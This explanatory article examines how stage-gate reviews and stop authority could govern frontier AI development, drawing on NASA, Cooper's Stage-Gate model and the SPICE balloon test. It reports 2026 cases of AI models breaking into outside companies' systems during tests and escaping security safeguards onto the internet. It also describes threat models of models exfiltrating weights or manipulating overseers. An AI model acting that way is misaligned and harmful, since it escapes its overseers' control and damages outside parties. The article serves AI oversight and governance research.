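# Stage-gate reviews and the authority to stop AI development projects

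## What a gate review is and why AI projects are hard to review this way

A stage gate is a planned point in a project where work may not continue without approval from a named person or group. The project is divided into stages, with a gate before each. At the gate, the team presents what it has learned, reviewers judge those findings against criteria they set beforehand, and then the person or group decides whether work continues. Manufacturers use gates to decide which new products to keep funding, and NASA uses them for spacecraft. Developers of advanced AI have begun to adopt the idea, mostly through frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer states which capabilities require which safeguards and when it would halt.

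A gate review can end in one of four decisions. A *go* starts the next stage. A *hold* makes the project wait, usually for evidence that the reviewers lack. A *redirect* requires the team to change its plan and come back. A *stop* ends the project, or at least the part under review. A meeting is a status report if it can only end in a go, with or without comments, or if its members can recommend a stop that nobody has to carry out. A gate review needs stop authority, which is the power to halt work rather than only advise.

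Gates suit projects that change a lot at a few known moments and little in between. A partly finished design for a chemical plant, for example, stays the same while a committee reviews it. It is much less clear whether gates can govern an AI model, whose abilities and surroundings keep changing between meetings.

### From engineering projects to Stage-Gate

Phased approval seems to have developed in large chemical and mechanical engineering projects from the 1940s on, though its early history is poorly documented. In these projects, nobody could know the cost of a plant until its design was well advanced. In 1958 the American Association of Cost Engineers created four standard classes of cost estimate to match the phases of development and approval, so that boards could tell how rough an early estimate was.

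NASA formalized the practice in the 1960s as phased project planning. *New-product Development Innovation and Commercialization Processes* describes it as an elaborate scheme for working with contractors and suppliers on very complex space projects, with a formal review at the end of each phase. The agency's later rules are more explicit about who decides. NASA (2013) defines a "key decision point" as the event at which a Decision Authority, one responsible official, decides whether a project is ready for its next phase. One or more reviews come first, including one by the governing management council. For programs and Category I projects, the official is NASA's Associate Administrator. Although many people examine the work, one official is responsible for the approval, so it is easy to tell afterwards who gave it.

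The version that spread through industry came from the management scholar Robert Cooper, who studied why some new products succeed and others fail. According to Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model*, the term "Stage-Gate", now his trademark, first appeared in print in 1988. NASA's reviews had not covered outside markets. At Cooper's gates, reviewers assess the business as well as the engineering, including whether customers want the product and whether it deserves funding more than the other projects competing for it.

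Cooper was also an early critic of his own method. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (1994), he called NASA's scheme the first generation and stage-gate systems the second, and complained that the second was too slow and bureaucratic. He wanted "fuzzy" gates that depended on the situation and could let a project through on conditions. *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, a review of the model's evolution, describes later hybrids in which teams work inside a stage in "sprints" of one to four weeks, building something, testing it on customers and revising it. So product developers had found, well before anyone tried to gate an AI model, that much of the important work happens between the gates.

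Cooper's figures on stage gates cover adoption, speed and commercial success. He cites a survey by a product-development association in which about 54% of firms worldwide used Stage-Gate or a similar structured process, and another that put American use far higher. The figures need some care because he owns the trademark in Canada and Europe, and the company that publishes his account sells the method. They are also not evidence that gates prevent harm to people outside the firm, which would be their purpose in AI governance.

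### One review, step by step

The gate before full development is a good one to follow, because early stages are cheap and this is where serious spending starts.

By the time of the meeting, the team has spent a stage building its business case. It has done market research and interviewed customers, studied whether the product is technically feasible, worked out the finances, assessed the risks and drafted a plan for the next stage. Cooper calls these outputs the gate deliverables, and the team knew in advance which ones it would have to show.

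The reviewers then apply their criteria, which Cooper divides into readiness (is the work mature enough to move on?) and business value. The review of his model instead separates criteria that a project must meet from those it should meet. A must-meet criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the product complies with the firm's health and safety policy, and a single no can end the project. Projects earn points on should-meet criteria, which help rank them against each other. The distinction matters for safety because a large market can offset a doubtful design when both are scored with points, but a high score elsewhere can't make up for failing a must-meet criterion.

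Cooper uses the term "gatekeepers" for the people who make the decision at a gate. They are senior managers from several functions who control the money and staff the project needs. The firm names them in advance for each gate. For the later gates of a large project, they are the leadership team of the business. The project team should attend the review, but it does not approve its own work.

Cooper calls the four outcomes go, hold, recycle and kill, where recycle means a redirect and kill means a stop. A go decision fixes the budget, the headcount, the timeline, the next set of deliverables and the date of the next gate. Cooper insists on this to prevent projects from being approved without resources. Gatekeepers can enforce their decisions because a project gets no resources without their approval, so a team that ignores them soon has nothing to work with.

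He compares the whole process to five-card stud poker, in which the bets get larger as more cards lie face up. If the gatekeepers of a commercial project release £2 million for the development stage, the firm can lose about £2 million before they meet again, leaving aside lawsuits and the like. They chose that sum with the risk in mind, and because it limits the firm's loss, reviewing the project only every few months is tolerable. But a stage's budget doesn't limit the damage it can do to the public, so a stage that costs very little can still do a great deal of harm.

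### The SPICE balloon test

The UK's SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) put a gate before an outdoor experiment rather than a product launch. The researchers wanted to know whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet. Their main funder was a public body, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which gave £1.6 million, according to *Canceled*, Cressey's news story for *Nature*. Nearly all the work took place at desks and in laboratories, but the team also planned one small outdoor test. A helium balloon would have held up a one-kilometre hose, and the team would have pumped about 150 litres of water (two bathfuls) out of the top. They would have used the measurements in computer models of a full-scale system at 20 kilometres.

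*Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023) describes a gate review of a project to spray water from a balloon over Cambridgeshire. Phil Macnaghten, the social scientist who chaired the review panel, recalled that the project had already passed ethical review and that its physical risk was negligible. But it was also Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology, so the funder wanted more than a safety check. The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member from civil society and two social scientists, and it applied five criteria.

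| What the team had to show | Result |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain clearly to outsiders what the project is and what it is for | More work needed |
| The team has described possible future applications and their effects, and can review them as information emerges | More work needed |
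| The team has a way to find out what the public and stakeholders think of those applications | More work needed |

Macnaghten labels the last three "passed pending". They came from a framework for responsible innovation that he, Jack Stilgoe and Richard Owen published in 2013, with SPICE as its main case. Under the framework, researchers are meant to anticipate consequences, reflect on their assumptions, include outsiders and respond to what they hear. No measurement of the balloon could have settled any of the three. The research councils funding the project did gather other evidence, by requesting workshops with members of the public for this gate. *Public engagement on geoengineering research* (Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011) reports on those workshops.

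The test was due in October 2011, and the team held a press briefing about it in September. News of a delay came on 29 September, and Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* put it at about half a year. The next day the project's leader, Matthew Watson, explained in *Testbed delay* (2011), on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, that the panel had recommended the delay and that the SPICE scientists and engineers supported it. The extra months were for talks with stakeholders. Watson already saw that environmental groups were wary of taking part, because they did not want to weaken their stand on cutting carbon dioxide. The panel had in effect asked the team for evidence that depended on these groups, which had good reasons to stay away.

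In May 2012 the team called off the test. Watson gave his reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. There were no international rules for such experiments, and he felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature, a view many of his colleagues did not share. There was also a patent application on the delivery technology, filed before anyone proposed SPICE. Most of the team learned its details only a year into the project. Both matters needed long discussion, but the balloon data would become less useful as the project neared its end, so Watson called any further postponement "a de facto cancellation".

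Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team and one of the patent's applicants, said the funder had never given the go-ahead. "It's their money," he said in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, and the team had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, the climate scientist who had directed the workshop from which SPICE emerged, said in the Science Media Centre's collection that the project never cleared its gate and that this alone was reason enough to postpone it.

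The gate clearly caused the postponement. The project had passed two safety criteria, the equipment was nearly ready, and without the panel the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011. The team itself decided to cancel, and all the project partners agreed. The panel only imposed a hold, but the project had a fixed end date, so a long enough hold would have ended it. The patent added a reason to cancel that none of the five criteria covered. SPICE is therefore weak evidence that a review panel will stop a project, but better evidence that a hold works when the funder controls the money and the delay hurts the team.

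Most of those involved agreed that the timing was bad. Macnaghten and Owen wrote in *Nature* in November 2011 that the governance framework should have existed before the project did, and that nobody should have announced a test date before the project met the criteria. Watson, the project leader, discussed their article in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011) and largely accepted this. He added that the team had announced the date in order to be open, and that it had needed clearer signals that a gate was coming. Cox, who ran the founding workshop, remembered the gate as part of the project from the start. If he and Watson could differ on that point, the rules had not been clear enough. A public date also makes a hold look like a failure, which puts pressure on reviewers to approve the project.

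Despite its troubles, SPICE was easy to gate because it had one outdoor event, one main funder, and equipment that sat idle while the panel deliberated.

### The life of an AI model

An AI model has no single launch of that kind. Its life has five rough stages.

The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. A model starts as an enormous set of more or less random numbers, called weights. The developer runs text, code and other data through the model and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting that data. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can test any of them.

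The next stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program or solving a mathematics problem, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers also use this stage to shape how the model treats people and which requests it refuses. RL can continue for many rounds, with developers adding new tasks as the old ones become too easy.

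*Internal deployment* is the developer's use of the model in its own work, often before any public release. Engineers may have it write code or run experiments, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public version will have.

Whether a developer can stop after *release* depends on how it releases the model. It can withdraw the model later if it keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't get them back.

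Developers then release *updates*, which can include further training, new features, different standing instructions, or higher usage limits. The product can keep the same name through many updates.

Gates could naturally go between these stages, as they do in Cooper's process, but in practice the stages overlap. Staff may be working with one checkpoint while RL continues on the next, and a company may use a released model to write code or produce training material for its successor. Overlap alone need not make gates unworkable, since Cooper says his own process is anything but linear. The harder problem is that the risk can change a good deal while the project remains in what its plan treats as a single stage.

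### Four ways the risk changes inside a stage

The most direct difficulty is that capability grows during training. In ordinary product development, the firm defines the product, then builds a prototype and checks it against the definition. A training run works nearly the other way round, because the developer chooses the data, the size of the model, the amount of computing and the tasks to reward, and afterwards finds out what it has made. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as a run gets bigger, but they are much less able to say when a particular skill will appear. A decision to go ahead before the run is therefore a judgment about a forecast, and the model that comes out some weeks later may be one that the reviewers never really considered. The project plan would show no new stage in the meantime, since the code, the chips and the budget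 are all the same. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because training that rewards a model for finishing long jobs on a computer also rewards it for getting around obstacles, some of which may be limits that the developer meant to keep.

*New tools and permissions* can raise the risk without further training. A model might at first only draft emails for a person to read and send. If developers then give it a terminal for running programs, a web browser, a set of passwords and several hours to work unsupervised, it can do things that the first arrangement ruled out, even though its weights are the same. Running a thousand copies of a model on one problem, rather than a single copy, can also change the risk. An engineer may make such a change by editing one line in a settings file, without realizing that it called for a review.

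The third source of change is *users, who find new uses*. Reviewers test the uses they can think of, but after release users find others. Some write software around the model that breaks a long job into steps, and get results that the developer's own tests never reached. Others discover wordings that get past its refusals. If the weights are public, they can retrain it. The fourth SPICE criterion was meant to address this problem in climate engineering by requiring the team to describe future applications and keep the description under review. Macnaghten's discussion groups with members of the public, held in December 2012, suggest the limits of such a requirement. Participants doubted that anyone could know the effects of climate engineering before deploying it, and they did not trust the boundary between research and deployment. These were opinions rather than findings, but the doubt is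 well founded for AI, because the fullest evidence about how people use a model arrives only after reviewers have decided whether to release it.

Finally, *the surrounding world changes* while the model and its users stay the same, so the reviewers' decision rests on conditions that no longer exist. A model that can exploit a flaw in common software is most dangerous before the software's makers fix the flaw, and much less dangerous once everyone has installed the fix. A model that gives laboratory advice becomes more dangerous if a company starts selling a ready-made version of a step that used to require a skilled technician. A hospital may begin by checking everything a model suggests and gradually come to check very little over a year or two. The danger can also fall, as in the software example, and a hold that made sense in spring may be pointless by autumn.

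An approval therefore covers a specific version of a model, with specific permissions and users, at a specific time. A project plan tracks only some of this. Software teams can record every version and permission and have any change trigger a review. But no change log covers the new ways people find to use the model or changes in the wider world, so someone has to check for those.

Gates on AI projects also lack the limit on losses that commercial gates have, unless the gatekeepers create one. They can partly do this by limiting what each go decision releases. For example, they might approve a fixed amount of computing rather than the whole training run, or admit fifty members of staff and withhold the passwords rather than approve internal use in general. This somewhat resembles Cooper's poker game, with permissions in place of chips. The match is imperfect because a firm knows exactly how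 much it risks when it releases £2 million, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do after another month of training. It fails completely for published weights, because a single go decision releases everything at once.

A hold on an AI project has the same weakness. The SPICE balloon stayed on the ground when the panel said to wait, but an AI model whose release is on hold may well keep running inside the company, where it can write code and use whatever access it already has. The hold spares the public one kind of exposure, but the other risks continue, and a team that can still use its model feels far less of the pressure that wore down the SPICE researchers. The hold therefore has to specify what must stop in the meantime.

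### Gates, monitoring and emergency stops

Because so much can change between gates, an AI project also needs other controls. These serve different purposes from a gate, though people often describe them as weaker or stronger versions of one.

A project can't pass a gate until someone approves it. The project team has the burden of proof and time to prepare. The reviewers can read at length, ask for another experiment and argue with one another. This makes a gate good for questions that need judgment, like the last three in the SPICE table, but it is useless for anything that happens between meetings.

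Continuous monitoring covers the time between gate reviews. People and software watch the system during training or use and compare what they see with limits chosen in advance. Unlike at a gate, the work continues unless someone objects, so the burden of proof is on the people monitoring it. They can detect a change within minutes, but only if it is a kind of change they thought to look for. Monitoring cannot stop the work by itself. If an alarm doesn't reach someone with the power to act on it, the problem is recorded but the work continues.

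An emergency stop is the fastest way to use the power to stop a project. Someone halts the work at once, on partial evidence, without calling a meeting or proving that harm would have followed. Some of these stops will be false alarms, and if a company punishes staff for them, staff will soon hesitate to act. The person on duty also needs to know beforehand what to switch off, because an AI system may be running in many places at once, and cutting off customer access does not stop a training run.

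An organization can have one of these and believe it has all three. SPICE had only a gate, which was enough because its balloon could do nothing while it sat in a warehouse. An AI company that relied on gates alone would have had no way to respond to an event like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. At a company with monitoring and an emergency stop but no gates, each new stage begins by default. Anyone who wants to prevent it must find grounds for an emergency, even when the only reason to wait is that nobody yet knows enough to proceed.

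A gate review is also useful after an emergency. The employee who halts a training run at night has judged only that it should not continue for the next few hours. Reviewers still have to decide whether it should ever restart and what the team must show first. Those decisions take longer, and reviewers should not make them during the emergency.

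## Place the reviews in the life of a model

An AI model has usually been running inside the company for weeks or months when its release comes up for approval, and it can do serious harm in that time. A gate just before release comes too late to prevent that harm. A company that wanted only one gate would probably still put it there, because reviewers could test the finished model before any customer used it. SPICE had its gate at the equivalent point, shortly before the balloon was due to fly.

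### Harm that comes before release

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from 2026 in which several companies' models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity skills, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a test by the security firm Irregular, after what Meta called a "misconfiguration" gave the model access to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused much of its training and evaluation in September after an internal model got past security safeguards and onto the internet.

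In a release review, a panel considers whether outsiders should have the model. Such a review would not have prevented these cases, because the developer or its contractor was running the model. Some of the tests measured skills that the panel would want to know about, so the company took the risk before any panel could meet.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes other ways harm could occur before release. A thief could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or the developer's own staff could misuse it. A capable enough model could copy its weights off the company's computers before training finished, manipulate the people overseeing it, or speed up AI research until they could no longer follow it. Theft and misuse by insiders are familiar problems in any firm with secrets. KTVU lists no model that copied itself out of its developer's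 control, so that danger remains a forecast, though a model that has found its own way onto the internet has completed one of the steps.

A model can also cause harm through its successor. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. By the time a panel considers a model's release, the model may already have written code and training tasks for its successor. If the panel refuses the release, the successor still keeps any faults that work introduced.

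### Six places for a review

| Review point | What reviewers can know | Harm a stop can still prevent | What a stop costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Forecasts, results from smaller models, the company's own readiness | Anything the new model might do | A later start than competitors |
| During pretraining | Test results from a checkpoint | Theft or misuse of a more capable model | Idle chips |
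| Before a large RL run | What the pretrained model can do, and which tasks the run will reward | Bad habits from RL, and break-outs during it | A costly model that is not yet much use |
| Before internal deployment | How a nearly finished model does the work planned for it | Damage to the company's systems, and faults passed to the next model | Slower work for the staff |
| Before new tools or permissions | How the model behaved with less access | Harm that needs the new access | One feature or experiment |
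| Before release | The fullest tests, and a record of internal use | Harm through outside users | Revenue, and perhaps a lead over rivals |

Reviews further down the table have better evidence, but there is less left to prevent and a stop is usually more disruptive. The review of new permissions is an exception, because it comes late but a stop there still causes little disruption.

*Before pretraining*, reviewers have no model to test, but they can check whether the company can protect the weights from theft and whether its staff can monitor a model of this size while it trains. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company also assesses significant new training methods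 before adopting them, both for safety and for whether people will still be able to monitor the model. That check belongs at this stage because a team can easily drop a method before a run but can hardly do so afterwards. ABC News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tests *during pretraining* are hard to interpret. The model continues text rather than following instructions, so a low score may mean only that nobody has yet taught it to answer questions. The team may have to briefly train a copy further to get meaningful results. Stopping at this stage wastes little finished work, because the checkpoint saves what the model has learned so far. The model normally has no tools yet, so the most immediate danger is theft, and a short review of test results and security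 is usually enough.

The review *before a large RL run* matters more, because the model starts to run programs and use tools during RL. Reviewers can read the list of tasks and ask which ones the model could pass by cheating, and what it could reach if it broke out of the computers it trains on. Changing the run will often be better than stopping it, since removing the worst tasks or cutting a network connection might delay it by only a few days. RL comes in many rounds, so the company has to define in advance what counts as large.

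*Before internal deployment*, a stop still keeps the model away from the company's code, passwords and research. The staff lose a tool that competitors may already have. Anthropic has accepted that loss at least once, when it pushed back the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model, according to Global News. This review is hard to time in practice because internal use has no launch day. Researchers try a new checkpoint as soon as it exists, then their colleagues ask for it, and within a fortnight half the company may depend on it. So the company needs a definition of internal deployment that an engineer can apply without calling a meeting. It might be the first use by anyone outside the team that trains and tests the model, or the first job in which the model can change company code.

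Reviews *before new tools or permissions* can be much smaller, because reviewers need only ask what the addition makes possible. A large company changes permissions too often for a committee to consider every change. The committee can write rules for ordinary changes and review only the serious ones, such as internet access, passwords, long unsupervised runs and anything that lets a model train other models. The rules also have to cover safety tests. Even those rules would not have been enough in the Muse case, because Muse got internet access by mistake, so no reviewer would have seen a request for it. Somebody also has to check that the barrier around the model works before the test starts.

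*Before release*, reviewers have the most evidence but usually the least freedom. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei, who is quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. Waiting for the finished model is of little use if nobody has time to test it, and companies have also rushed this stage. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving safety testers days with a new model, sometimes less than a week, while GPT-4's testers had six months.

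### Pause checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that work stop by default at points like these. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks) and runs it as a single project. Her "pause protocols" include formal checkpoints between stages of development. As at any gate, the burden of proof would be on the team, which could proceed only with an affirmative safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next stage is safe enough.

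A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or refuse major steps, particularly training a new model or widening a system's permissions. At each checkpoint, a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Between checkpoints, either the technical staff or the leadership could call an emergency pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, but it has no track record. The early checkpoints look weakest, because before pretraining a safety case has no model to describe and can rest only on forecasts and precautions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports risk assessments at the start of training and at the start of internal use. However, he thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable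 given the current state of the science, and he would rather cap the computing power that goes into AI research than block models because they lack matching safeguards.

A board that demanded proof of safety before pretraining would probably refuse every run or get used to accepting weak arguments. It would do better to check what it can inspect at that point, such as the security of the weights and a working way to halt the run, and to require the full safety case once there is a model to test.

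### Where company frameworks and the EU Code put assessments

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set out when or how often to run evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Not all of the promised evaluations are gates, and the frameworks differ in where they put the gates.

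In Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, when the gate applies depends on what the model can do. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, which means a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The main gate for a High model is therefore just before deployment. The stricter rule for Critical models also depends on testing often enough during training to notice that a model has reached that threshold.

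Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment, and the last two can cause trouble before any customer uses the model. This version extended the company's safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research. Of the company rules described here, this comes closest to a gate before internal deployment.

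Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026, after METR's comparison. The earlier policy had committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. The third version has a table that lists capability thresholds alongside the company's planned mitigations and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it made the change in response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the most important commitments are a safety roadmap, periodic Risk Reports, and points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto big advances in capability. The vetoes could work as gates, but periodic reports are less suited to that because a model might finish training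 and go into internal use between two reports.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer to a full set of review points. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at trigger points during development, which they may define by training compute, stage of development or a change in access. They also agree to complete a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the EU market. METR notes that they must sort each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The full assessment is therefore compulsory only at the end of development, and the company picks most of the earlier review points itself.

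Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more reviews on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on how to slow AI development, proposed that the law require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and that the government be able to block either step. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that a developer should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Their essay did not put numbers on the thresholds.

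Thresholds follow the risk more closely than stages do, but a company learns that it has crossed one only if it is testing at the time. The start of training or of internal use is easier to spot, so it makes sense to hold reviews at those points and use test results to set how demanding each review should be. Someone also has to judge the answers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory assessments but asks who would decide whether one was good enough, and he suspects that any company could game them. Amodei's assessments would only report on a project's status unless they came with the power to block it.

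### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic also delays one kind of internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay and called it an experiment.

Suppose a model finishes training on 1 March. Until mid-March, it may not do capability research, such as developing a better training method for its successor. During that time, it may look for holes in Anthropic's security or help with safety research if Anthropic has found it safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After mid-March, it may do capability research too.

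The exemption is reasonable, because a new model may be the best tool available for finding security flaws, and a ban on safety work would slow the people who need the time. But safety work is hard to separate from work that improves the next model. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for the sake of alignment. A model that repaired a faulty environment would be doing safety work and also giving its successor better training. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic throughout, objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. The post grants that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge this, but finds no promise that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the model. The complaint is fair, and a log would take very little effort.

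There are two other gaps. The time limit starts when training ends, although staff can use a checkpoint before then. Anthropic also decides whether a modest improvement "advances the frontier".

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. His argument starts from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. In his account, this ranges from using models to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to having a model build its successor, which then builds its own, without any person taking part or understanding the work. He thinks the second may soon be possible and that no company should do it, and he proposes the wait as a principled line between the two. It would give human researchers time to study each model before it works on the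 next, and Global News quotes him as saying it would prevent the process from "accelerating out of control". He wants a law because, he writes, nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

Global News points to pressure from investors and competitors to explain why Amodei's own company waits only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his rivals do the same. Häggström guesses that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point of no return, so waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. Lifland used a model of AI progress instead.

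| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians, and Lifland stresses that those for the longer wait are highly uncertain. He also assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he considers generous. A rule worded like Anthropic's would probably achieve less.

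### A wait with no review at its end

As Amodei words the commitment, the wait ends automatically after 14 days. Anthropic says it will extend its pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January, but it attached no such condition to the 14-day wait. Capability research can therefore begin when the tests are only half done, and if a tester finds on day 13 that the model hides its mistakes, somebody has to intervene to extend the wait. The check that a model is safe to use internally does not settle whether it should be used for capability research, since a model can be safe enough to hunt for security flaws and still be a poor choice for designing its successor.

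Even so, the wait does some good, because it delays matters a little and, in Lifland's view, is practice for longer waits. If Anthropic spends the two weeks on testing, its testers will have more time than some of OpenAI's reportedly had in 2025. A fixed wait also works when nobody can agree whether a model is safe. A company under pressure can argue its way through a review, especially one it runs itself, more easily than it can justify ignoring a fixed date.

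The legal version would be stronger because an agency could lengthen the wait. But the agency would have to find grounds for an extension before the period ran out, while the company would only have to wait. With a gate, the 14 or 60 days would instead be a minimum, and the model would then stay out of capability research until a named person or body had seen the test results and approved its use, however long that took. Anthropic may already have suitable people in the executives, directors and trustees who can veto big advances.

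## Set how often reviews happen and what triggers them

Reviews at set points in a model's life can be far apart, because a reinforcement learning run may last months and internal use has no natural end. A company therefore also needs a limit on how much time or training may pass between reviews. The right limit depends on how fast the model is improving and how long it takes to stop the work.

### How far a model can pass its threshold

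Suppose a company has promised to halt a project when the model's score on some capability reaches a threshold. The score doubles every *D* days, and reviews start every *T* days. Testing the model, reaching a decision and shutting down the work take another *L* days, during which the model keeps improving.

In the worst case, the model scores just under the threshold at one review, passes, and crosses the threshold the next day. Nobody looks again for *T* days, and a stop takes *L* days more. The model has then had *T* + *L* days to improve, which is (*T* + *L*)/*D* doublings, so it can exceed its threshold by a factor of up to

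2^((*T* + *L*)/*D*)

To prevent this overshoot, the company can divide the threshold by the overshoot factor and use the result as a warning level. If a model is below the warning level at one review, and *D* is right, a stop ordered at the next review will take effect before the model reaches the threshold. If the model is above the warning level, the company can't safely wait for the next review.

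The best-known figures for *D* come from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. It later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so 89 days may be a little short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives "roughly every four months", or about 122 days.

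The table applies both doubling times to a slow and a fast schedule. The last column uses an invented threshold of 40 hours, the length of a working week.

| Review interval (*T*) | Time to stop (*L*) | Doubling time (*D*) | Largest overshoot | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 days | 30 days | 89 days | 5.3 times | 7.6 hours |
| 183 days | 30 days | 122 days | 3.4 times | 12 hours |
| 30 days | 14 days | 89 days | 1.4 times | 28 hours |
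| 30 days | 14 days | 122 days | 1.3 times | 31 hours |

With half-yearly reviews and the faster doubling time, the company must either risk ending up with a model that can do 210-hour tasks or act when the model can do 7.6-hour tasks, about seven months before it would reach the threshold. Managers who want fewer reviews must therefore accept much earlier stops. A sensible compromise would be to review a model twice a year while it is far below its threshold, and monthly once it has passed the lower warning level.

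Reaching and carrying out a decision one day faster reduces the overshoot as much as shortening the interval between reviews by a day. If the company will tolerate an overshoot of 1.5, and capability doubles every 89 days, *T* and *L* can total at most 52 days. A company that needs 30 days to stop would have to start a review every 22 days, while one that needs 14 days could review every 38. If stopping took 30 days, even constant testing would leave an overshoot of about 1.3.

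METR calls its results above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones. The monthly schedule's warning levels of 28 and 31 hours are therefore beyond what METR can measure well, and a company would have to write longer tasks or act at 16 hours. The measured horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, a more than tenfold difference that is larger than any overshoot in the table. METR's upper estimate for the 50% figure was over 20 hours, which it attributed to noise from limited data. A cautious reviewer would compare the top of such a range with the warning level.

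Task length is also not the same as risk. A model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and a model could give a poisoner useful advice in a minute. The calculation is safest when it uses a test that measures the danger in question and a doubling time taken from that test.

### Evidence that progress is speeding up

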